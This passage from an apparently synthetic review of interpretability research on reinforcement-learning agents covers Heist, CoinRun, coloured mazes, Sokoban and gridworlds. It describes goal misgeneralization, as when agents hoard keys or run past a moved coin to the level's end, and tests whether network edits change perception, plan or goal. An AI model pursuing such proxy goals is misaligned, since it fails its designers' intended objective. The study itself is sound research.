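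Researchers could use the game's existing locks to test the perception account. Suppose the blue and green keys are both within reach, and a blue lock blocks a third corridor that leads to the gem. If adding 4.8 makes the network represent the blue key as already collected, the agent should sometimes walk up to the blue lock and try to pass without the key, particularly if the researcher removes the green key. If the edit only makes the green key more attractive, the agent should fetch the blue key before trying the lock.

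### Keys in any order

Langosco and colleagues built a variant of Heist, called Keys and Chests, that gives the agent something closer to a free choice. Any key opens any chest, opening a chest uses up one key, and only chests earn a reward. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and the detours delayed its reward. The agent was now pursuing keys for their own sake rather than as a means of opening chests. The Heist agent that goes for a blue key in a maze without locks may be doing something similar.

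The choice of levels matters for detecting this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* notes that with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys behaves much like one that values only chests, but with 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values keys makes long detours. Keys in this game are interchangeable, so the game can't be used to test whether an edit changes the agent's preference for one kind of key over another.

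A better game for that purpose would have keys in three colours, each opening a separate chest with its own reward, and no required order. The best first key would then depend on the layout, so an agent trained on such levels would have a reason to compare distances. The researcher could first measure how distance affects the unedited agent's choice of key. Suppose it is equally likely to choose blue or green when both are ten steps away. An edit that strengthens the pull of green might make the agent equally likely to choose either when green is fifteen steps away and blue is ten. An edit that hides blue would make the agent walk past a blue key right beside it, however far away the green one was.

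Mazes with blue and red keys but no green key provide a further check. If the edit acts only on green, the agent's choices between blue and red should stay the same. If the edit hides blue, the agent should go to red. This comparison is nearly useless in the original Heist, because the fixed key order means the unedited agent almost never prefers red to blue.

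## Changing what the agent sees: CoinRun and coloured-object mazes

A change in perception explained many of the results in the maze and in Heist, although the interventions weren't intended to cause one. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues deliberately made such a change by editing a CoinRun agent so that it largely stopped detecting one kind of hazard, then counted its deaths by cause. The pattern of deaths is a useful comparison for less clear cases, such as the CoinRun agent that ignores a moved coin, or maze agents that seem to care more about an object's colour than its shape.

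### Finding the hazard detectors

To finish a CoinRun level, the agent has to dodge buzzsaws and moving enemies on its way to the coin at the far right. Hilton and colleagues trained a network with five convolutional layers on this task for about 2 billion time steps. Like the maze network, it outputs an estimate of future reward. Because the coin is the only source of reward, this value estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level.

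They concentrated on the third convolutional layer, where the features were easiest to interpret, and measured how much each activation contributes to the value estimate. Let $A(x)$ be the layer's activations for picture $x$ and $F$ the rest of the network, so that $F(A(x))$ is the value estimate. The gradient of $F$ gives the estimate's sensitivity to each activation, but only near the current values. Hilton and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient along a straight line from zero to the current values and multiplied the result by the activations, entry by entry:

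$$\text{attribution}(x)=A(x)\odot\int_0^1\nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\,d\alpha$$

The attributions for one picture divide the value estimate among the activations, measured from a baseline in which every activation is zero, so they add up to $F(A(x))-F(0)$. A buzzsaw ahead would normally produce negative attributions, because it makes finishing the level less likely.

Hilton and colleagues collected attributions from a few thousand frames and summarised them with non-negative matrix factorization, which finds a small number of recurring patterns in a table of numbers. Each pattern is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of channels. They labelled the directions by looking at the parts of the frames where each was strongest, and found directions for buzzsaws, enemies moving left and coins. These labels are only guesses about what the network uses each direction for, so the researchers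 tested two of the labels by editing the network.

### Blinding the agent to one hazard

Let $v$ be the direction for buzzsaws and $h$ the activations at one position. The matrix

$$P=I-\frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes from $h$ whatever lies along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Hilton and colleagues multiplied the next layer's weights $W$ by $P$, so that this layer no longer responds to the buzzsaw direction anywhere in the picture. The directions lay close to single channels, so the edit came to much the same as disconnecting one channel.

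This edit changes weights rather than activations, so it stays in place until someone reverses it. Because $(WP)h=W(Ph)$, it has exactly the same effect as ablating the direction from the next layer's incoming activations at every step. No connections bypass this layer, so the edit also removes the signal for all later layers.

Each version of the network played 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed, according to what it hit.

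| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Unedited, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The first edit made buzzsaw deaths about 34 times as common and did not increase any other kind of failure. The second made deaths from enemies moving left about 29 times as common, but it also raised the number of levels lost to enemies moving right from 12 to 97. Hilton and colleagues report no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, yet this increase is far too large to be due to chance. The likely reason is that enemies can turn round, so an agent that failed to detect an enemy moving left may run into it just after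 it has turned.

### What selective failures rule out

The first edit affected behaviour only where buzzsaws matter, as one would expect if the network had lost information about buzzsaws. If the edit had damaged the agent's ability to jump or time its moves, every hazard should have become more deadly. If the agent had stopped heading for the coin, it should have failed many levels without hitting a buzzsaw, but it still finished 87% of all levels.

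Damage to perception can also be less selective. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues use a change in the picture's contrast as an example of a capability failure, since the agent can no longer play properly. Losing track of one kind of object leaves the agent's skills intact, so it is easier to mistake for a new goal, especially when the agent normally approaches that object. Subtracting the cheese vector, which mostly amounts to hiding the cheese, sent the mouse to a new destination, whereas the blinded CoinRun agent still went to its old one.

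For comparison, the last row of the table shows the effect of making buzzsaws invisible in the picture the agent sees. This raised buzzsaw deaths by 31.8 percentage points, while editing the network raised them by 12.4, or 39% as much. Further rounds of editing increased that share to about 50% at most without harming the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, just as the maze network seems to register cheese outside the eleven channels.

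An agent that still detected buzzsaws but no longer avoided them would die in the same way, so selectivity alone doesn't rule out that kind of change. The argument for blindness is that the edit removes part of the buzzsaw signal for everything downstream, including the value estimate. If the agent had only stopped avoiding buzzsaws, the estimate should still fall as much as before when one comes into view.

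Mistakes by the unedited network suggest that the estimate would be a sensitive check. The estimate once rose from 95% to 98% for a single step, when the network falsely detected a coin in a yellow-brown background shape next to a wall. Another time it fell from 94% to 85%, when the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

### The ignored coin

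The CoinRun agent that runs past a moved coin may not pursue coins, or it may fail to detect a coin in an unusual place. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) investigated this in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* by applying Hilton and colleagues' tools to levels with moved coins. They also ran Hilton and colleagues' published network in these levels, and it ignored the coin as their own agents did.

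In ordinary levels, that network's value estimate appears to rise because of the coin, so a positive attribution is a poor guide to what the agent will pursue elsewhere. Hilton and colleagues had described one way this can happen. Every training level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimate in training, but they give different estimates once the coin is somewhere else.

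In the levels with moved coins, the attribution maps generally gave the coin no positive value. The directions were also harder to label. Ordinary levels had produced one clear coin direction, but here several directions responded to coins, and some of those also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. jbkjr and Langosco considered this somewhat inconclusive. They got a clearer result by following the value estimate through one run, where the estimate rose far more as the agent approached the end wall than it did for the coin.

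Hilton commented on the post. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he raised several problems with the analysis:

- The published network had learned on the original CoinRun, whereas the levels with moved coins came from the later Procgen version. That version lacks the grey squares in the top left corner, which display the agent's speed. A direction that responds to coins in the published network also responds to one of these squares, so the change of version could have affected it wherever the coin was.
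- The researchers used the levels with moved coins both to choose the directions and to measure their attributions. A coin direction with a weak effect might still have been there but missed the selection. Hilton suggested choosing the directions in ordinary levels and measuring them in the altered ones.
- A drop in the coin direction's attribution could mean that the early layers activate it less, or that the later layers give it less weight. Hilton expected a mixture of both.
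- The example pictures for a direction are its most extreme cases. They may be full of coins even if the direction gives coins only a small weight.

None of the project's members replied to him under the post, but the final version of their paper has a better test of the value estimate, one that does not depend on choosing directions. The first version, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), had demonstrated only the behaviour. For the final version, the researchers compared the value estimates for 950 pictures from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

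This does not answer Hilton's question about early and late layers, because the estimate would be the same whether the network failed to detect the coin or detected it and gave it no weight. The same problem affects a behavioural test in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a paper on how to tell what an agent intends. An agent that runs to the end of the level to get the coin should no longer do so once the coin is placed directly in front of it. The agent still ran to the end, so the paper concludes that it did not intend to get the coin. But an agent that wanted the coin and failed to detect it in its new position would also have run to the end.

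The end wall is an easier case. The value estimate peaks when the agent touches the wall, so the convolutional layers, which also feed the action probabilities, must carry information about it. A failure to detect the wall therefore can't explain why the agent runs straight through it when it is permeable.

A patching experiment could do something similar for the coin. The researcher would record the activations around a coin at the end of an ordinary level and copy them to the position of a moved coin, leaving out those that depend on the wall. The moved coin should be on a high platform that the unedited agent passes under, so that the agent would not reach it just by moving right. If the patched agent jumped for the coin, the early layers had not been registering it properly. If it ran on, the cause would more likely be in the later layers, although the patch could also have failed because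 it was unnatural.

Changing the training levels does not separate these possibilities. Koch and colleagues placed the coin at a random location in 2% to 11% of training levels, and the agent ignored it less often as the percentage rose. Training on such levels favours both detecting coins in new surroundings and going to them.

### Colour, shape and one colour channel

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It reliably went to the gem, as though it had learned to pursue yellow things rather than lines. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

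They first noticed that objects could disappear when the game shrank each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the network received it. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. So in many of the original tests, the agent could not have chosen the red line by sight.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version, with five-by-five mazes, no dead ends and objects redrawn in pure colours. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the training levels. Each agent then played 1,000 test levels with two objects. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of levels counts as a full preference.

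Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred it, while others still went to the gem. A general preference for colour over shape does not explain this difference, since neither line is yellow.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation that depends on how the network receives colour. Each picture consists of three grids of pixel values, the red, green and blue channels. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so a network can learn to detect a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. On the plain black backgrounds they used next, a red line does not appear in the green channel, and a green line does not appear in the red one.

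| Channel the network uses | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Red line or green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Both visible | Only the gem visible | Only the red line visible |
| Green | Only the gem visible | Both visible | Only the green line visible |

Where both objects are visible, the line looks exactly like the training target in that channel, so the agent should go to the line. The same agent can therefore seem to prefer colour in one test and shape in another, even though it detects the target in the same way in both.

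On black backgrounds, 100 new agents split roughly evenly between choosing a red line and a green one. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. According to the table, agents that prefer the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They did, with an $R^2$ of 0.56, so the first preference accounts for 56% of the variation between agents in the second.

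That relationship is fairly strong but leaves a good deal unexplained. Agent 8894, named after its random seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so shape seems to have affected its choices. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible in only one colour channel. A yellow line looks identical to the training target in that channel, so these agents should have chosen a yellow line over a red gem. They split about evenly between the two, and the researchers don't know why.

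Ramanauskas and Şimşek also inferred which colour channel each network uses only from the agent's choices, without examining any activations. This inference is best supported when two objects differ in just one channel. Two of the 512 agents they trained to reach a white line did not prefer it to a yellow line. White and yellow differ only in blue, so these two networks probably ignored the blue channel.

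### When the detector settles what counts as the target

If an agent chooses the gem because its network doesn't register the red line, it is wrong to say the agent prefers the gem. A maze containing only the red line would show whether the network registers it. An agent that registers the line but prefers gems should go straight to the line, which takes a trained agent about four steps on average. An agent that doesn't register the line should take as long as it takes to reach an invisible object. That time has to be measured for each agent, because some reach invisible objects in 38 steps on average, whereas moving at random takes 96.

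An agent whose network uses only the green channel can be described as pursuing yellow lines with a detector that ignores red light, or as pursuing lines that contain green light and detecting them accurately. The first description reflects what the designers intended, but the reward fits both because every target in training was a yellow line. Copying the detector's activations from a run with a green line into a run with a red one wouldn't show which description is right, since the agent should go to the red line under both. Further training on new objects raises the same difficulty, because it could change the detector and leave the rest of the network as it was.

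Even when the network clearly registers all the objects, the agent's ranking of them may come from the detector. Suppose the detector in agent 8894 responds most strongly to green lines, less to red lines and least to yellow gems, and the later layers steer the agent towards whichever object produces the strongest response. The agent's order of preference is then the order of the detector's responses. An edit that weakened the response to green lines enough would make the agent choose red ones, and this could equally accurately be called a change in perception or a change in preference.

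## Changing the route while the destination stays fixed: Sokoban and a two-route gridworld

In the maze and in Heist, editing a network changed where the agent ended up. An edit can also change most of an agent's moves without changing where it ends up. The clearest examples come from the puzzle game Sokoban, where researchers edited a network's representation of the agent's future moves. In up to 98.8% of test levels, the agent took a longer route than usual and still solved the puzzle. Such an edit controls the agent for many steps, so it could easily be mistaken for a change of goal if nobody checked the outcome.

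### Sokoban and the DRC agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a Sokoban agent that uses a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) network. The network has three convolutional layers with memory, each with 32 channels of 8 by 8 activations, where each position corresponds to one square of the playing area. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each pass is called a tick. Unlike the maze network, it can carry forward what it computed earlier, but it too has no separate part that predicts what a move will do.

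DRC agents nevertheless behave as if they plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that making the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%, and that the extra time helped most on harder levels. Without this forced wait, the agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box. When the researchers made it stand still for the same number of steps instead, it usually played the rest of the level in much the same way, so the circles seem to give it extra time to compute.

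### Plans and goals

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A goal, as used so far, is the outcome the agent heads for. On the satellite navigation device, the plan is the highlighted route. A driver can drag that route onto another road without changing the destination, and every instruction for the next hour may be different.

Changing the layout helps distinguish an agent's plan from its goal, because a new wall can force the agent to find another plan that serves the same goal. Bush and colleagues added walls partway through some levels, blocking the route along which the network planned to push a box. In their examples, the network switched to another route to the same target. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network took the shortcut in some levels and kept its old route in others. An agent can therefore follow an outdated plan for a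 while, which makes it look as though it valued the route itself.

Whether something counts as a plan or a goal also depends on the scale. Sending the left-hand box to the upper target is a goal if we consider only that box, but it is part of the plan for the whole level, since another assignment of boxes to targets might work equally well. The goal for the level is to have every box on a target. An agent with a different goal would skilfully produce some other arrangement, such as a row of boxes along a wall.

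### Reading the stored moves

Bush and colleagues suspected that the network keeps its plan square by square. They looked for two pieces of information about each square:

- whether the agent will step onto it again, and from which direction it will do so next
- whether the agent will push a box off it, and in which direction the next push will go

Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The correct answers come from what the agent did in the rest of the level.

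The probe for each piece of information has a vector $w_k$ of 32 numbers for every value $k$. It multiplies these numbers by the 32 activations that one layer has at the square, adds up the results, and picks the value with the highest total. With only 160 numbers in all, the probe has little capacity to solve the level by itself. It predicted the agent's future moves far better than a similar probe that received the board instead of the activations. Giving the probe the neighbouring squares as well hardly helped, so the network seems to store the information about a square at that square's position.

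When the predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow over the first few ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three waiting steps to do so when it was fourteen squares long. A network that traces a route back from the end of the corridor in stages would show this pattern.

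### Forcing the longer route

The probe's vectors can also serve as edits. To make the network register the value $k$ at the square $(x,y)$, the researchers add the vector to the activations $g_{x,y}$ at that position:

$$g_{x,y}\leftarrow g_{x,y}+w_k$$

Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or long path, and 25 in which it can push a box to a target by a short or long route. They rotated and reflected these levels to get 200 of each kind. The unedited agent takes the short route.

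To make the agent take the long path, the researchers added the "never" vector to the squares of the short path at every step. They also added a direction vector at the first square of the long path until the agent stepped onto that square. The network had to work out the rest of the route. They steered boxes the same way, using the vectors for pushes. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the long path and solved the level.

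As a baseline, they repeated the edits with vectors of similar length from untrained probes with random weights. The table gives average success over five probes of each kind, with standard deviations for the random ones.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
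| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

Success includes solving the level, so the edited agent reached its usual goal at least this often. When it succeeded, the edit had changed its plan without changing its goal. The percentages are less informative about the failures because they don't distinguish an agent that took the short route from one that got stuck.

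The random probes did surprisingly well on the agent's route, but their results varied widely. In the third layer, the five results had a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one random probe must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Because there are only two routes, almost any disturbance along the short one may make the network switch to the long one. The high scores for the agent's route are therefore weaker evidence about what the vectors represent than they appear. The box edits in the third layer provide a cleaner comparison, because the trained probes succeeded in 80.6% of levels and the random ones in 4.1%.

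The "never" vector may also work by changing what the network perceives. Neither the agent nor a box can enter a wall, so every wall square in the probes' training data had the label "never", and the vector may partly mean "wall". If so, the edited network represents the short path as blocked, and the agent takes the long way for the same reason as when a real wall appears. Training a probe for walls and applying it before and after the edit would help settle this. Either way, the agent still has the same goal.

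These edits also do not meet the working definition of a goal representation, because they do not carry over to other layouts. Bush and colleagues had to choose the squares separately for each level design, because marking a particular row of squares "never" is useless once the walls are elsewhere.

### Editing one move at a time on harder levels

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on standard levels from a difficult set. They edited only the current square of the agent, box or target, and counted how often the agent's next action changed as intended. They raised the probe's score for the chosen direction to a set level and reduced the scores for the other values to zero. This method is more precise than adding a fixed vector.

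Edits to the box directions worked in 49.3% of cases, but edits to the agent's own directions worked in 7.1%. The agent seemed to resist pushes that would leave a box stuck, so the researchers also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked without an obvious deadlock. For box directions, this happened in 82.5% of cases. But three independent attempts, each with a 49.3% chance of success, would succeed at least once in 87% of cases, so the 82.5% figure is not in itself evidence of resistance.

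When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the agent usually found a better one and followed it. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this happens because their edit changes only one square, and the activations at all the others still conflict with it. This would also explain why the agent resists bad pushes. The recovery may therefore not be due to the agent's goal, but it does show that the edit left intact whatever the network uses to work out where the boxes should go.

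They also tried to change which target the agent would deal with next, which is closer to editing a destination. This worked in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% when any of several alternatives counted. The edits may have failed because the probe's vector doesn't match what the network uses. The probe scored 54.3 on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms, compared with 86.4 for the box directions. Even a successful edit would have changed only the order or assignment of targets, which is part of the plan for the level.

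### Path channels

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study by several of the same researchers, shows that researchers can read the plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and many mark future moves directly. A strong activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Some of these channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two pushes in different directions for the same square.

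The researchers inspected every channel and classified 59 as path channels. Twenty of these show where boxes will go, ten show where the agent will go, and 29 combine several directions. Of the remaining 37, eight hold the agent's next action, eight mostly mark the targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

To test this classification, the researchers wiped what the chosen channels had carried over from earlier steps and calculated their activations again from a single observation. This removes the stored plan but keeps anything the network can recompute from the board. Wiping the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the two groups differ in size, the researchers also wiped 37 path channels chosen at random. That cut the share by 41.3%, about four times as much as wiping the 37 other channels.

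The network evidently relies on the path channels to store its plan. The result doesn't show that the channels marking targets are unimportant, because targets are visible in every observation and those channels recover their content at once after the wipe. An unsolved level doesn't indicate a new goal either, since an agent that keeps losing its plan will fail many levels even if its goal is unchanged.

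### Why the highest score is the weakest evidence about goals

The researchers then edited the channels according to their labels to change the agent's next action. They tested 10,000 moves and counted a case as a success if they could divert the agent to any alternative.

| Edited channels | What they hold | Agent diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled next-action | The next move, repeated across the whole grid | 99.7% |
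| Grid next-action | The next move, marked at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement | Future pushes of boxes | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement | Future steps of the agent | 53.2% |

The order of the computation helps explain the table. The network first works out routes for the boxes in the box-movement channels. It then copies these routes into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind a box to push it, and adds the agent's walks between boxes. The grid next-action channels pick out the step that starts at the agent's current square. The pooled next-action channels spread this step over the whole grid, and the final layers turn it into action probabilities.

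The 99.7% score for the pooled channels is unsurprising because, like the direction channels in the maze network, they sit just before the output. The edit would therefore work equally well on an agent whose goal was to line boxes up along a wall.

The box-movement channels have a lower score but reveal more, because they represent pushes that may be dozens of moves away. An observer can follow them to see which target each box is heading for, although they contain only the route.

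The agent-movement channels score lowest because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves with and without a push. This probably also explains why Taufeeque and colleagues had so little success with the agent's directions, while Bush and colleagues had more success with the agent's route than with the routes of the boxes. In the levels with two walking paths, the agent chose its path before it reached any box.

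### What editing the target channels would test

Editing the eight channels that mostly mark targets would come closer to changing the agent's goal than any edit to its routes. Suppose a researcher removes the mark from a real target and places it on an ordinary floor square. If the network plans towards whatever these channels mark, the path channels should form a new route back from the marked square without being edited, and the agent should push a box there. The same edit should work in levels with quite different walls.

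The experiment may fail for a reason unrelated to goals. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the network starts new routes near the targets using signals directly from the picture, which it receives again at every tick. At least some target channels stop routes from running past the target, so moving the mark might only cut routes short at the wrong square. The researcher would probably have to change the signals from the picture as well.

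At that point, the edit would change the network's perception, as if someone had painted a target on the floor. Like the cheese in the maze, a target has only one use, so the network may not represent "this is a target" separately from "boxes should go here". This makes Sokoban a poor game for separating a goal from a perception, though it is a good one for separating a plan from a goal.

### A preference for short routes without a record of length

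The Sokoban agent normally takes the shortest route. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* attributes this to how the network forms plans. Routes grow by about a square at a time from both ends, and the first one to connect a box with a target suppresses its rivals. Short routes usually win because they connect sooner. This explanation does not require the network to have learned to value short routes, although its training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for every step.

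The researchers checked this in a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They started the network with both routes partly drawn, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because it reached the target with stronger activations. When the researchers left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the network chose the shorter one. This is a single level, but it shows that the network can choose a route almost twice as long without any change to the target or the walls. The researchers describe a preference for the plan nearest completion as the network's true value in this case, but it could just as well be called a side effect of the way the network searches.

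The study goes further and presents the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. It cites as evidence the planning process and a learned value function in the path channels, where targets contribute positive activations and obstacles negative ones. The evidence for planning is good, since the researchers traced the process down to the weights and found similar structures in four more networks. The value function is less certain, because Taufeeque and colleagues had looked for a representation of how good each plan is and found none, though with low confidence. Making the network plan competently for another outcome would show more directly where its goal lies, but neither study reports doing this.

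### Steering a simpler agent between two routes

A much smaller agent shows that researchers can change the route even if the network stores no plan. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a policy network only to get from a start square to a goal square. The agent can pass above or below the middle of the grid. Both routes take at least four moves, and the unedited agent uses the upper one in 43% of runs. The researchers wanted to make the agent favour one route without changing its weights.

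They compared their method with three ways of building an edit from contrasting runs. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) subtracts the average activations of lower-route runs from those of upper-route runs. COAST filters the activations to keep patterns typical of the desired runs. K-Steer trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of run apart and moves the activations towards the desired class.

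Policy gradient steering instead asks how the activations $h$ would have to change to make a particular action more likely. Suppose the agent saw $o_t$ and took action $a_t$, and let $G_t$ be the reward that followed, which is positive for the upper route and negative for the lower. With $b(o_t)$ as a baseline for comparison, the steering vector for runs by the agent itself is

$$v=\mathbb{E}\big[(G_t-b(o_t))\,\nabla_h\log\pi(a_t\mid o_t)\big]$$

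The gradient $\nabla_h\log\pi(a_t\mid o_t)$ is the direction to move the activations to make the action more probable. The researchers average these gradients, with a positive sign for actions that led to the upper route and a negative sign for those that led to the lower route. This gives one fixed vector, and they add a multiple of it to the activations at every step. Subtracting it favours the lower route.

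| Method | Upper route, when steered up | Lower route, when steered down | Average number of moves, when steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43% | 57% | 4.36 |
| Random vector | 45% | 57% | 4.36 |
| CAA | 41% | 52% | 4.33 |
| COAST | 49% | 51% | 4.61 |
| K-Steer | 45% | 56% | 4.34 |
| Policy gradient steering | 82% | 83% | 4.54 |
| Fine-tuning the weights | 86% | 92% | 4.59 |

None of the contrastive methods did much better than a random vector. Policy gradient steering came close to fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and it worked nearly as well with just one example run per route.

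As in Sokoban, steering changes the agent's route but not its destination. Poupart and colleagues do not tabulate how often the steered agent reaches the goal, but their other results suggest that it nearly always does. The number of moves hardly rises, and at every square the move with the highest average probability leads towards the goal.

### Why the contrast between runs fell short

At the start square, the agent sees the same thing whether it is about to go up or down. Its network has no memory, so its activations are identical too, and the contrast at the point of decision is

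$$h_{\text{up}}-h_{\text{down}}=h-h=0$$

The unedited network gives both moves a substantial probability, and a random draw then selects one. Before that draw, the activations are the same whether the run will take the upper or the lower route. CAA still produces a vector because it averages over all the steps of each run. But that vector reflects the difference between being on the upper route and being on the lower one, so there is no particular reason to expect that adding it at the start square will make the agent go up.

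Mini and colleagues avoided this problem with the cheese vector because their two runs used different pictures. The Sokoban network avoids it because it has memory and settles on a plan before it acts, so the same board can occur with different stored moves. Those stored moves give a probe trained to predict future moves something to detect, which the two-route policy would not.

### The upper route, or just "up"

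The gradient method works at the start square because moving up and moving down have different gradients even when the activations are the same. But its success is weak evidence about what the network already represents, because it searches directly for a change that makes certain actions more likely, and it can find one whether or not the network contains anything like a route.

The published action probabilities suggest that the vector mostly encourages the agent to move up. At the start square, the probability of moving up rises from 0.42 to 0.73, as intended. In the top right square, where the agent has to move down to reach the goal, the probability of moving up also rises, from 0.05 to 0.19, and the probability of moving down falls from 0.93 to 0.75. An edit that made the agent prefer the upper route should not make this last step less likely.

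In this grid, the agent only has to choose a route at the start square, so a push upwards is enough to change the route. Poupart and colleagues caution that an effect on behaviour doesn't establish what a steering vector means. A grid in which the upper route begins with a step down would distinguish a push upwards from a preference for the upper route. An agent with a push upwards should then take the wrong route or bump into a wall, while one that prefers the upper route should start by going down.

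If the preference survived that test, closing the upper route would show whether it had become part of the agent's goal. If only the plan had changed, the agent should turn round and take the lower route to the goal square. The agent should instead keep trying to enter the upper corridor, even with the lower route open, if its goal now included passing through that corridor.

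## Did further training change the goal? Comparing an agent before and after

Editing activations leaves a network's weights unchanged, but further training changes them, so explaining why a retrained agent behaves differently means comparing two networks. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, retrained maze agents on new targets and found that the old targets often still had some influence on the agents' behaviour. They did not intervene on activations, so their results don't show what changed inside the agents. Swapping activations between the old and new versions of an agent could help show this, but researchers have mostly tried it on language models.

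### Retraining on a second object

Each maze in Brown and Young's experiments is an 8-by-8 grid where each square has a 20% chance of being a wall. In the basic training setup, the maze contains one target object, which has a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring). The agent gains 1 point for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it.

Brown and Young first trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then made copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red and black objects. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. They trained a further 190 agents in mazes that also contained an object worth nothing.

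To measure preferences, they placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 pairs of objects. Some of the objects were green or had one of two shapes that no agent had been rewarded for reaching.

Nothing in training on a single object obliges an agent to choose consistently between two unfamiliar ones. Brown and Young checked this by giving every object a score $V$ for each agent, so that

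$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A-V_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agents favoured in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. The agents' choices were therefore fairly coherent.

Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, possibly because the maze walls are also black. The effects of the first training stage often persisted after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

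The outcome was different when the two targets shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross developed an even stronger preference for red, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained on the red cross alone. It already went for red things, so it could reach the red cross without learning much about crosses.

### A model of how preferences build up

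Brown and Young built a simple model to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. An object with features $\phi$, such as red and cross, has the value $V=\phi\cdot Sw$. The ten numbers in $w$ change during training. The matrix $S$ is the same for all agents and describes how readily each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others.

Each stage of training pushes the value of the target towards a fixed level, $1/\tau$. If the stage lasts long enough to reach that level, and the maze holds no other object, then

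$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi$$

The numerator is the amount by which the agent undervalues its new target. If the agent already values the target enough, the second stage changes nothing. The table shows the formula's results with Brown and Young's fitted numbers, assuming all values start at zero.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross shape | Value of diamond shape |
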